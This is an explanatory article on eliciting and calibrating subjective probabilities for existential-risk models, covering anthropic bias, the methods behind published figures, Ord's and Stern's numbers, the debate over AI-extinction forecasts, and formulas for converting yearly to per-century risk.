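# Eliciting and Calibrating Subjective Probabilities for Existential Risk Models

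## Why existential risk models rest on judged probabilities

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Researchers usually divide its sources into natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, and man-made ones, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They try to estimate the probability of each hazard so that governments and funders can compare them and decide which to work on. Because humanity has never suffered such a catastrophe, many of these estimates come from people's judgement.

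The word "probability" has two common senses. In the frequency sense it reflects how often an event occurs over many repetitions, as with the throws of a die. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly someone expects an event. The subjective sense dominates the study of existential risk, according to Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Whoever states such a probability should give reasons for it and revise it when evidence arrives. The rule for revising is Bayes' theorem:

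P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence E (the "prior"), and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this approach for AI, with an expert's judgement as the prior and the results of tests on a new AI system as the evidence. People who start from different priors tend to reach similar probabilities if there is plenty of evidence. But the prior largely determines the result when evidence is scarce, and Beard and colleagues are firm that it is scarce for existential risk.

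Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probabilities from people. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* recounts that risk analysts have depended on it for more than fifty years in work on nuclear safety, earthquakes, volcanoes and public health, because data on rare disasters are always insufficient. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. If a well-calibrated person gives 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should happen. Checking calibration requires outcomes, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field in which feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

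### A small model

The simplest model of existential risk multiplies the chances of surviving each hazard. With three hazards, the chance that humanity survives the century is

S = (1 − n) × (1 − b) × (1 − a)

where n, b and a are the probabilities of destruction by natural events, by an engineered pandemic and by AI. Multiplying them in this way assumes that the hazards are independent. The three probabilities are the model's inputs, meaning numbers that it takes as given and does not compute.

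Data can set an upper limit on n. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts the natural risk at probably less than 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 over a century. For b and a, a modeller might use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century in *The Precipice* (2020), which are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. The chance of survival is then 0.9999 × 0.967 × 0.9, or about 0.87, which leaves a 13% risk.

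The two judged inputs produce almost all of that 13%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give a far more cautious upper bound for natural risk, 1 in 14,000 a year. Using it in the model multiplies n by about sixty but raises the total only from 13.0% to 13.6%. Halving Ord's figure for AI cuts the total to 8.2%.

Experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of two. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, report that other researchers consider human extinction through an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but do not exclude it. Ord offers his figures only as a guide to the right order of magnitude, and the review finds some guesswork in them. It also notes that his total for all hazards, about 1 in 6, is close to the 19% that a 2008 survey of specialists gave for extinction before 2100. The survey answers were judgements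 too, so this agreement is weaker support than it appears.

### Why past frequencies cannot supply the inputs

Risk assessors in other fields use data on past events when they can. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* states that assessors may be able to derive a probability statistically if they have relevant and reliable data on similar past outcomes, and that otherwise they must obtain it by expert judgement. There are no past cases of human extinction from which to estimate a probability.

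The nearest substitute is the length of time humanity has survived, and the ceilings on natural risk are based on it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If μ were 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as all but excluded. The tighter ceiling of 1 in 870,000 comes from the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* and a looser standard, which excludes any rate that would have made survival less than 10% likely.

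This reasoning holds only for hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. By the same formula and the looser standard, surviving that long rules out only extinction rates above roughly 3% a year. At 3% a year, humanity would have about a one-in-twenty chance of lasting a century. There is no record for a technology that nobody has built yet.

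Human extinction would also leave nobody to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that long survival gives a false sense of security, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived, however often such disasters strike elsewhere. They therefore use the ages of planets to estimate the risk. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but Earth formed late. From this they derive a limit of one sterilising natural catastrophe per billion years, which explicitly excludes most man-made hazards. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, name the problem and conclude that historical frequencies systematically understate the rate of events that destroy their observers.

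Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects that conclusion. In the usual analogy, an angler whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas replies that it matters why the net has large holes. If someone had designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, humanity's long survival is evidence that fatal events are rare, and in Thomas's analysis this evidence cancels the bias that the others describe.

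Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested their ceilings against this objection using several models of how observers arise. The simplest model changed the ceilings by less than a factor of two. The bias became severe only when they assumed that observers could almost never appear early, an assumption they considered implausible. The dispute has limited importance for the small model because it concerns natural hazards, which contribute very little risk in most of these analyses. Thomas also agrees that there is little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

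### The methods behind published figures

In 2013 Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel examined ways of estimating the probability of human extinction. They noted that researchers and commissions were calling the risk high, but found that none of the existing estimates came from a rigorous method suited to the task. They recommended combining several methods.

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Of the 66 sources, 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on the opinion of the author or other people, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. The reviewers then rated ten methods, some not yet applied to existential risk, on how well they use limited evidence (rigour), how well they express doubt and counter bias (uncertainty), how easily a small research group can apply them (accessibility), and how useful their results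 are for policy and communication (utility).

| Method | Where the number comes from | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Statistical reasoning from our place in human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models and extrapolation | Past frequencies, or a curve through smaller events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | A diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a probability at each point | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
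| Bayesian networks | Linked variables with conditional probabilities | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Existing climate, epidemic or astronomical models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | The average or median of many judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
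| Weighted aggregation | An average that favours some judges over others | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced elicitation | Judgements after training, guided questioning or discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Prices at which people trade on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The authors call this assessment informal. It is itself a set of expert judgements, and no one has been able to score the methods against actual existential catastrophes.

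The methods in the upper half of the table also involve judgement. Two sets of researchers estimated the chance that a laboratory escape of modified influenza would start a pandemic. They used the same toy model, which had only two main steps, an infection in the laboratory and a failure of containment. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million because they interpreted the historical data differently. Bayesian networks handle dependence between events well, but when evidence is sparse, their results can depend heavily on the modeller's choice of priors. A modeller who avoids asking experts for the final probability may still have to ask them for its components.

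Elicitation scores much better when the organisers do it carefully. A single expert's unexplained opinion is easy to obtain but expresses uncertainty poorly. Beard and colleagues rate "enhanced solicitation" well above it, and among the best of the ten methods overall. One of their examples is an unpublished exercise by David Manheim, who asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. Many at first rejected the idea. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. He ended with useful answers and reasonable consensus. One specialist still called the event impossible, but now argued that public health measures would always stop the disease in time, which was a reason others could examine.

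Beard and colleagues wanted far more work of this kind. They singled out the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and see an anonymous summary of the group's reasons after each round, and noted that nobody had yet used it to quantify existential risk. They also knew of no case in which superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments on short-run questions, had tried to predict human extinction.

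More recent studies have narrowed both gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists judged short- and long-run threats to humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts gave probabilities for different levels of harm from AI over five years. Five years is a short horizon for existential risk, but the study shows that a large panel can produce probabilities for different levels of severity, which many older sources lack.

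### Severity and cost

That lack was the first complaint of Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), who replied to the review in 2020. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum's own summary of the reply, starts from the fact that any definition of existential catastrophe sets a minimum severity. Its probability is therefore a product:

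P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity reaches the threshold, given the event)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the risk of human extinction from nuclear war in 1962 by combining a president's impression with an assumption. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction through nuclear winter, the risk that year was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000, more than four times the paper's most cautious upper bound for natural risk. Researching the 0.1% figure requires quite different knowledge from judging the odds of war. It depends on smoke, harvests and survivors' ability to cope, and climate scientists still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere.

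Beard and colleagues had set their own threshold at the collapse of civilisation. Baum points out that most of the studies they surveyed do not give the probability of reaching it, and so do not quantify existential catastrophe as the review defines it. The criticism is fair, though the reviewers had themselves warned that for some claims the severity remained to be determined. For a modeller it means that a published probability of nuclear war or of a large eruption cannot serve directly as an input for extinction. (Survey organisers face the same choice of threshold when they word a question; a common one for a "global catastrophe" is the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years.)

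Baum's other main point is that good risk analysis has no shortcuts, because the methods reviewers rated as producing better results were generally also rated harder to use. In the table, adapted large-scale models score high on everything except accessibility, and analytical arguments do the reverse. Weighted aggregation is an exception, with low marks for ease of use and little better for quality. Elicitation fits the general pattern, and participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) named the scarcity of experts and the expense of the procedures among its chief limits. Baum adds that an analyst should ask whether a decision depends on the number at all before trying to estimate it.

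Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, answered that they accept the trade-off but believe the field could easily become both more rigorous and more accessible. They also remark that "existential catastrophe" is partly a normative term, so the choice of a threshold may depend on values as well as facts. Their original review had already identified some easy improvements. Authors can explain their reasoning and state how unsure they are with almost no effort. According to the review, a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to state their own uncertainty reliably, yet few people who had published subjective probabilities of existential risk mentioned having done any.

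## Telling a guess from an estimate

Readers can't tell from the figure 1 in 1,000 alone whether its author computed it from data, arrived at it by judgment, or needed some number to make a model run. Writers on existential risk have no agreed terms for these cases, and what one calls an "estimate" another calls a "guess". Other writers' usage will often differ from the four definitions that follow.

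A derived probability is computed from data or a tested theory by a stated method. Among existential risks, asteroid impact comes closest to having one. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe the calculation in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Researchers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

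An estimate comes from a method that its author states fully enough for someone else to repeat and correct, though parts of it may rest on judgement. Martin Hellman's 2008 figure for the yearly risk of nuclear war qualifies. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, set out its parts, which multiply as follows:

yearly risk = 0.06 × 1/3 × P₂ × P₃

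Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have started a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, which gives 0.06 a year. One of the three became such a crisis, which gives the 1/3. P₂ is the chance that a crisis of this kind leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and P₃ is the chance that this use grows into full-scale war. Hellman put both between 0.1 and 0.5, drawing on the impressions of people involved in the Cuban crisis. Multiplying the four inputs gives between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 a year. Two of the inputs are judgements, but other researchers can see and rework all four. In a 2013 study of accidental war between the United States and Russia, Barrett and colleagues kept three crises in fifty years only as their highest value. They took one as the most likely value and allowed for zero, in case such crises can no longer happen.

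A guess is a number that someone gives from judgement, without a method that others could follow. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. Rees knew a great deal about the hazards, but nobody else could work out how he got from that knowledge to 50%.

A working assumption is a number that a modeller fixes so that a model can run, whether or not anyone believes it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed in 2017 that one in ten thousand pandemics arising from laboratory research would threaten humanity's existence. They wanted a realistic lower limit, to support an argument that biosafety research was neglected. (The extinction figure in the Stern Review on climate change is another example, since Nicholas Stern chose it to set a discount rate.)

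A reader can classify most numbers as guesses or estimates by asking what method produced the number, whether someone else could repeat the method and get a similar answer, what finding would change the number and by how much, and whether its author believes it or uses it only because a number was needed. On the third question, Hellman's figure would double if historians decided that a second of the three events had been as severe as the Cuban crisis. A guess may also change with new evidence, but only its author can say by how much.

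Rowe and Beard recommend that authors state what a probability is for. They point out that people use probabilities to predict catastrophes, to rank priorities and to coordinate their work, and that coordination needs only a figure that enough people will accept. Hellman omitted the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 from the count, apparently to avoid seeming alarmist. According to Rowe and Beard, he later understated the risk on purpose because he thought more people would take a lower number seriously.

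Such distinctions tend to disappear when one author copies a number from another. The informal 2008 survey of specialists came with a warning to treat its results cautiously. A 2015 report on global risks used the survey as its only source for the probability of unknown future risks.

### Toby Ord's table

Ord's table in *The Precipice*, which gives the 1 in 6 total for the coming century, is probably the most useful place to try the labels, because so many people borrow its figures. Ord explained several of them in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) discusses many of the others.

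| Hazard | Ord's figure | Basis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | A 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity, times a 20% chance of then losing control | Guess in two parts |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement that deliberate design makes a disease far more dangerous | Guess |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | Judgement | Guess |
| Other man-made risks, such as lasting dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | Judgement | Guess |
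| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | Research on each hazard, weighed by judgement | Guess |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Humanity's survival record, adjusted for modern conditions | Estimate |

Combining these figures as in the small model gives a total risk of about 18%, close to Ord's 1 in 6. AI accounts for more than half of the total.

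Ord's figure for natural pandemics is closer to an estimate than his figure for engineered ones, because he starts from a derived limit, the ceiling on natural risk, and then considers what has changed. Air travel spreads disease faster, but medicine and quarantine have improved and people live in more places. He concludes that the risk is probably still in the same region as the ceiling. Another person could follow this argument and disagree with a particular step. Ord also gives reasons why engineered pandemics would be much worse than natural ones, chiefly that someone may be trying to kill as many people as possible. These reasons support a higher number, but they do not show why it should be 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 10 or 1 in 300.

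The figure for AI is a borderline case. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly surpass humanity this century can raise the 50% to 90%, which raises the product to 18%. But both parts are still judgements, and Aird finds it unclear what event the figure covers. It might cover only AI systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also include systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner or upset the balance between nuclear powers. Anyone trying to repeat the judgement would first have to decide which of these to include.

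New findings do change Ord's views. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reports that the risk from climate change has been falling, partly because scientists now understand better how strongly the climate responds to carbon, and that the risk of nuclear war has risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The direction of each change is clear, but there is no formula for calculating its size from the finding.

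Ord believes his numbers, which he describes as best guesses that already allow for serious efforts to reduce the risks. He thinks the total would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as before. But a modeller who copies his 1 in 10 into a model without sharing his view of AI is making a working assumption, so the same number can need a different label depending on who uses it.

Ord also asks readers not to treat his numbers as "completely objective", and says that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. The total would be about 47% if every figure were three times too low, and about 6% if every figure were three times too high. Aird thought this margin was surprisingly narrow for the subject. The true risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than Ord's figure, though it cannot be a hundred times higher, because that would exceed 100%. Aird's doubt seems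 justified, because nothing about this kind of judgement limits its error to a factor of three.

### When a derived number is worse than a guess

The labels show where a number came from, but not how far to trust it. For example, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a curve fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extended it to an attack that kills everyone, and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. This is a derived probability, based on a large body of data and a method anyone can repeat, but titotal advises against taking it very seriously.

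The curve is a power law: the probability that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^−(α−1). The constant α determines how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. The data appear to come from *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012). Clauset and Woodard wanted to estimate the probability of an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001. A simple version of the law, with α = 2.4, fitted even the existing data badly. It predicted that 4.0% of deadly attacks would kill ten or more people, but 7.5% did. Clauset and Woodard therefore fitted the law again to only the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people.

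Unlike their question, which lay near the edge of the evidence, extinction lies far beyond it. The observed trend covers about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and titotal had to extend it over seven more. A very slight downward bend in the line would make the answer a thousand times smaller. Small errors in α also have large effects over that distance. Eight billion deaths is 800 million times as many as ten, so adding 0.1 to α divides the probability by 800 million to the power 0.1, which is nearly eight. Titotal notes that α varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period studied. Across that range, the answer changes by a factor of more than ten trillion.

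Conditions can also change. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) gives the example of a forecaster in 1864 who asks how many American presidents will be killed in office over the next forty years. History up to that point would have given an expected number of zero, but assassins killed three.

A practised forecaster with no explicit method can do better than this on some questions. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) cites studies showing that people who often state probabilities tend to be well calibrated, and that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. Many of these numbers are guesses by the definitions above, but they deserve trust because the forecasters' earlier predictions came true at about the stated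 rates. That record mostly concerns the near future, though, and Rowe and Beard put the usual range at up to twelve months.

When good data bear directly on an event, a guess is usually less accurate than an estimate based on those data. Titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, reasoning that a lower figure would be overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower.

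### The case against probabilities of AI extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every published probability of extinction from AI is a guess and that nobody can show which guesses deserve trust. They consider the three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or a personal record of success.

Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of similar events whose frequency the forecaster can use. A car insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city, and choosing different drivers might change the result by about 20%. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Before anyone knew whether Greece would leave the euro, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who developed the study of superforecasters, suggested treating a possible exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change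 of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can work. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it partly does for asteroid impacts. AI forecasters have tried something similar by assuming that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far weaker than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't address whether people could control such a machine.

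That leaves judgement, and judgements differ widely. In the tournament that Karger and colleagues held in 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave answers too close to zero to see on the published graph. The participants' written explanations contained little quantitative modelling. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the participants had no special knowledge that made their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

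Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record can show who is good at judging the risk of AI extinction. They argue that skill at calling elections is no evidence of skill at foreseeing an alien landing, and that AI extinction is about as remote from the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves. They add a statistical argument that exaggeration of small risks "is simply empirically undetectable". Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The two forecasters answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

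That goes too far, because the result depends on the mixture of questions. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so almost all the others add noise. A test that contains only rare events needs far fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and 1% is right each time, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Relevance is the greater difficulty. An examiner could assemble 300 unlikely events in politics or engineering, but success on them would still be weak evidence that someone can forecast loss of control over AI.

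Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That may be a reasonable rule for policy, but a modeller can't use it to judge whether the published numbers are too high or too low.

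Their conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They are concerned with governments, which owe citizens an explanation when they impose burdensome policies, such as a ban on openly released AI models. They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, or to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity. They want forecasters to publish their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They would also prefer forecasts of nearer and more measurable outcomes, such as the economic effects of AI.

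### Whether anyone can do without a number

One reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a loss worth $100 trillion. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the risk is above

$10 billion / (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government may refuse for other reasons, such as lacking a justification that citizens could accept. But they use probabilities themselves. They write that the 15% figure Lina Khan gave when she headed the US Federal Trade Commission is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic about technology. They also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. A reader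 replied that this is hard to know if the risk is as uncertain as they claim, and asked whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk turns out to be high.

In the Slate Star Codex essay *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), Alexander defends invented numbers by comparing them with the unaided intuition people would otherwise use, which can be very poor. One example is a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In its usual form, 1% of the women tested have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. By Bayes' theorem, a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of cancer, yet most doctors put it at around 80%. A doctor who had forgotten the 1% and guessed 3% would get about 20% from the same formula, which is still wrong but much closer than the intuitive answer.

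The example works because the doctor guesses only one input and knows the others and how to combine them. In a model of AI extinction, every input may be a guess, and the structure may be disputed too. One commenter on the essay raised this objection, warning that multiplying ten or twenty invented numbers may give an answer further from the truth than a direct judgement would. Another said that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to test how changing them affects the conclusion. A third worried that "a fairly small chance" sounds to listeners like a casual remark, while "a probability of 0.05" sounds as if it came from a technical manual. Alexander accepted that people should mark invented numbers as invented. Titotal later added that such numbers will probably be poor, and that users should always know which of their results depend on them.

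Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, gives a different reason for stating numbers. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he points out that legislators who hold hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large. Published numbers let people disagree precisely. He compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have maintained since the 1960s.

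A later project at the institute supports the point. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group typically gave a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. Yet both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was about when the danger would come, and the participants would have been unlikely to discover this if they had only called the risk "serious" or "remote".

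None of this shows that 25% or 0.1% is close to the truth. Karger says that researchers do not know how to elicit very low probabilities and that both experts and superforecasters might be wrong. He also concedes that a policymaker will find it hard to rely on a number from a group of strangers without an explanation of the mechanisms behind it, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor demand. They disagree more about what to do in the meantime. Karger's argument is more helpful to someone building a model, since the model needs an input and a stated guess is easier to challenge than a hidden one. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger where the model's output would be used to justify a costly law.

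### Confidence measures

Rowe and Beard propose that authors state their confidence in each probability they give. They take the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports how probable a finding is and, separately, how good the grounds for it are. In 2013, for instance, the IPCC wrote that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the northern hemisphere for 1,400 years, with "medium confidence". "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, and the confidence level combines the strength of the evidence with the agreement among experts. An author using this scheme might have high confidence in a figure for asteroid impacts and low confidence in one for AI.

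Alexander would object that a probability isn't meant to describe how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone believes to be biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask. Alexander is right about what probability means, but readers of a published table can rarely question its author, and a confidence statement gives them information about the evidence in advance. Unlike the probability alone, it also helps show where further research may be more valuable, because new evidence is likely to shift a low-confidence figure further.

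The IPCC's verbal scale for probabilities is too coarse for existential risk. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, which would put Ord's figure for nuclear war together with risks a million times smaller. Authors would do better to keep the number and borrow only the IPCC's statement of confidence. They could also give a range, but Rowe and Beard warn that readers misuse ranges. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. Some readers may take such a wide range as proof that nobody knows anything and ignore the risk, even though an upper end of 7% a year is a reason to pay attention.

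Agreement among experts doesn't always mean that an estimate is good. Titotal describes how a prominent thinker might suggest a 5% probability for some new hazard, and others might then start from that figure or defer to it until 5% looks like a moderate consensus. The experts would then agree because they had all relied on the same guess.

A rating of the strength of evidence also has to account for its relevance. Rowe and Beard suggest ranking probabilities by how arbitrary they are, with observed frequencies at the top, then judgements reached by a clear method from substantial evidence, and intuitive guesses at the bottom. A sound confidence statement would give a low rating to the estimate of 3 in a billion for extinction by terrorism, because none of the thousands of recorded attacks it is based on killed even a millionth of humanity. A careless reader of the ranking would place the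 estimate near the top because it comes from so many recorded attacks.

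## Using per-year and per-century risk figures

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe should state the period it covers. Ord's 1 in 6 is for a century and Hellman's figures for nuclear war are for a single year, so readers must convert them to the same period before comparing them. The conversion usually assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which the people who supplied the figures may not have believed.

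### The Stern Review's 0.1% a year

One of the most widely copied yearly figures for human extinction comes from a report on climate change. The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, compared the cost of cutting emissions now with the damage this would prevent over the following centuries. Economists make such comparisons with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year people have to wait for it. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, sets out the standard formula, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey:

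discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the discount rate on future wellbeing itself. Stern held that people's wellbeing matters equally whenever they are born. The only reason he accepted for a δ above zero was that humanity might die out before those future people exist.

If humanity faces a constant extinction rate of δ per year, its chance of surviving t years is e^(−δt), and the value of wellbeing t years away is multiplied by that probability. The Stern Review sets δ at 0.1% a year. According to its technical annex on discounting, this gives almost a 10% chance of extinction within a century. Stern's team add that even this seems high, because humanity could hardly have lasted so long if it had always faced such a rate.

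The choice of δ has a large effect on the Review's results. In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, a defence that Stern co-wrote, Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) estimate that unchecked climate change is equivalent, in their central case, to a permanent loss of about 11% of consumption per person. Raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% reduces that loss by 7.8 percentage points. They class both δ and η as ethical aspects of the model.

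SJ Beard, who led the review of 67 published claims, explained Stern's 0.1% figure in a comment on the forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*. According to Beard, Stern wanted the highest discount rate he could justify ethically. A high rate makes distant climate damage count for less, so a case for action that still holds at that rate is more convincing. The only justification Stern accepted was the chance of extinction, and Beard thinks 0.1% was the highest figure Stern could propose without seeming alarmist. Beard calls it "just a guess" that people later used "as if it was something quite different". Beard compares it with the UK death rate, about 0.8% a year. If Stern's figure were right, extinction would account for more than a tenth of the average person's risk of dying in the near future.

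Remarks by Stern and his co-authors support much of this account. They used 0.1% as a discount rate, and the remark in the annex suggests that they thought it was near the top of the plausible range. Beard infers that Stern wished not to seem alarmist, but nothing in those remarks confirms this. In the terms of the previous section, the 0.1% figure is a working assumption.

Later writers often took Stern's figure for an estimate. One forum poster, who was telling people that humanity had about a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, listed Stern's figure, converted to 9.5% a century, as a source. The poster also listed an informal 2008 survey and a 2016 report on global catastrophic risks, but the report drew on Stern and the same survey. The poster admitted that this was weak support and asked readers for something better.

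Mintz-Woo's paper gives another reason not to infer an extinction probability from a discount rate. Mintz-Woo argues that a modeller may discount for any event outside the model that would make the decision irrelevant to everything that follows. Extinction is one such event. Another would be the invention of a cheap machine that removed all excess carbon from the air, since it would largely cancel the effects of earlier climate policy. A discount rate that covers all such events should be higher than the probability of extinction alone.

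### Converting between periods

Let r be the risk in one period, given that the event has not happened before. The chance of getting through n periods is then

S = (1 − r)^n

and the risk over the whole time is 1 − S. To go the other way, from a total risk R over n periods to the risk in each, the formula is

r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

Stern's figure of 0.1% a year implies a risk of about 9.5% over a century, since 0.999^100 ≈ 0.905. Ord's total of one in six over a century is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.18% a year, since 1 − (5/6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.0018.

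| Risk per year | Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (tightest ceiling on natural extinction) | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 in 14,000 (most cautious ceiling) | 0.7% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 37% |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 9.5% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.18% (Ord's total) | 16.7% | 1 in 83 million |
| 0.2% | 18.1% | 1 in 500 million |

Here, "surviving" means avoiding the event the figure describes. Ord's total includes permanent disasters that would leave some people alive, so its last entry is not the chance that any humans remain.

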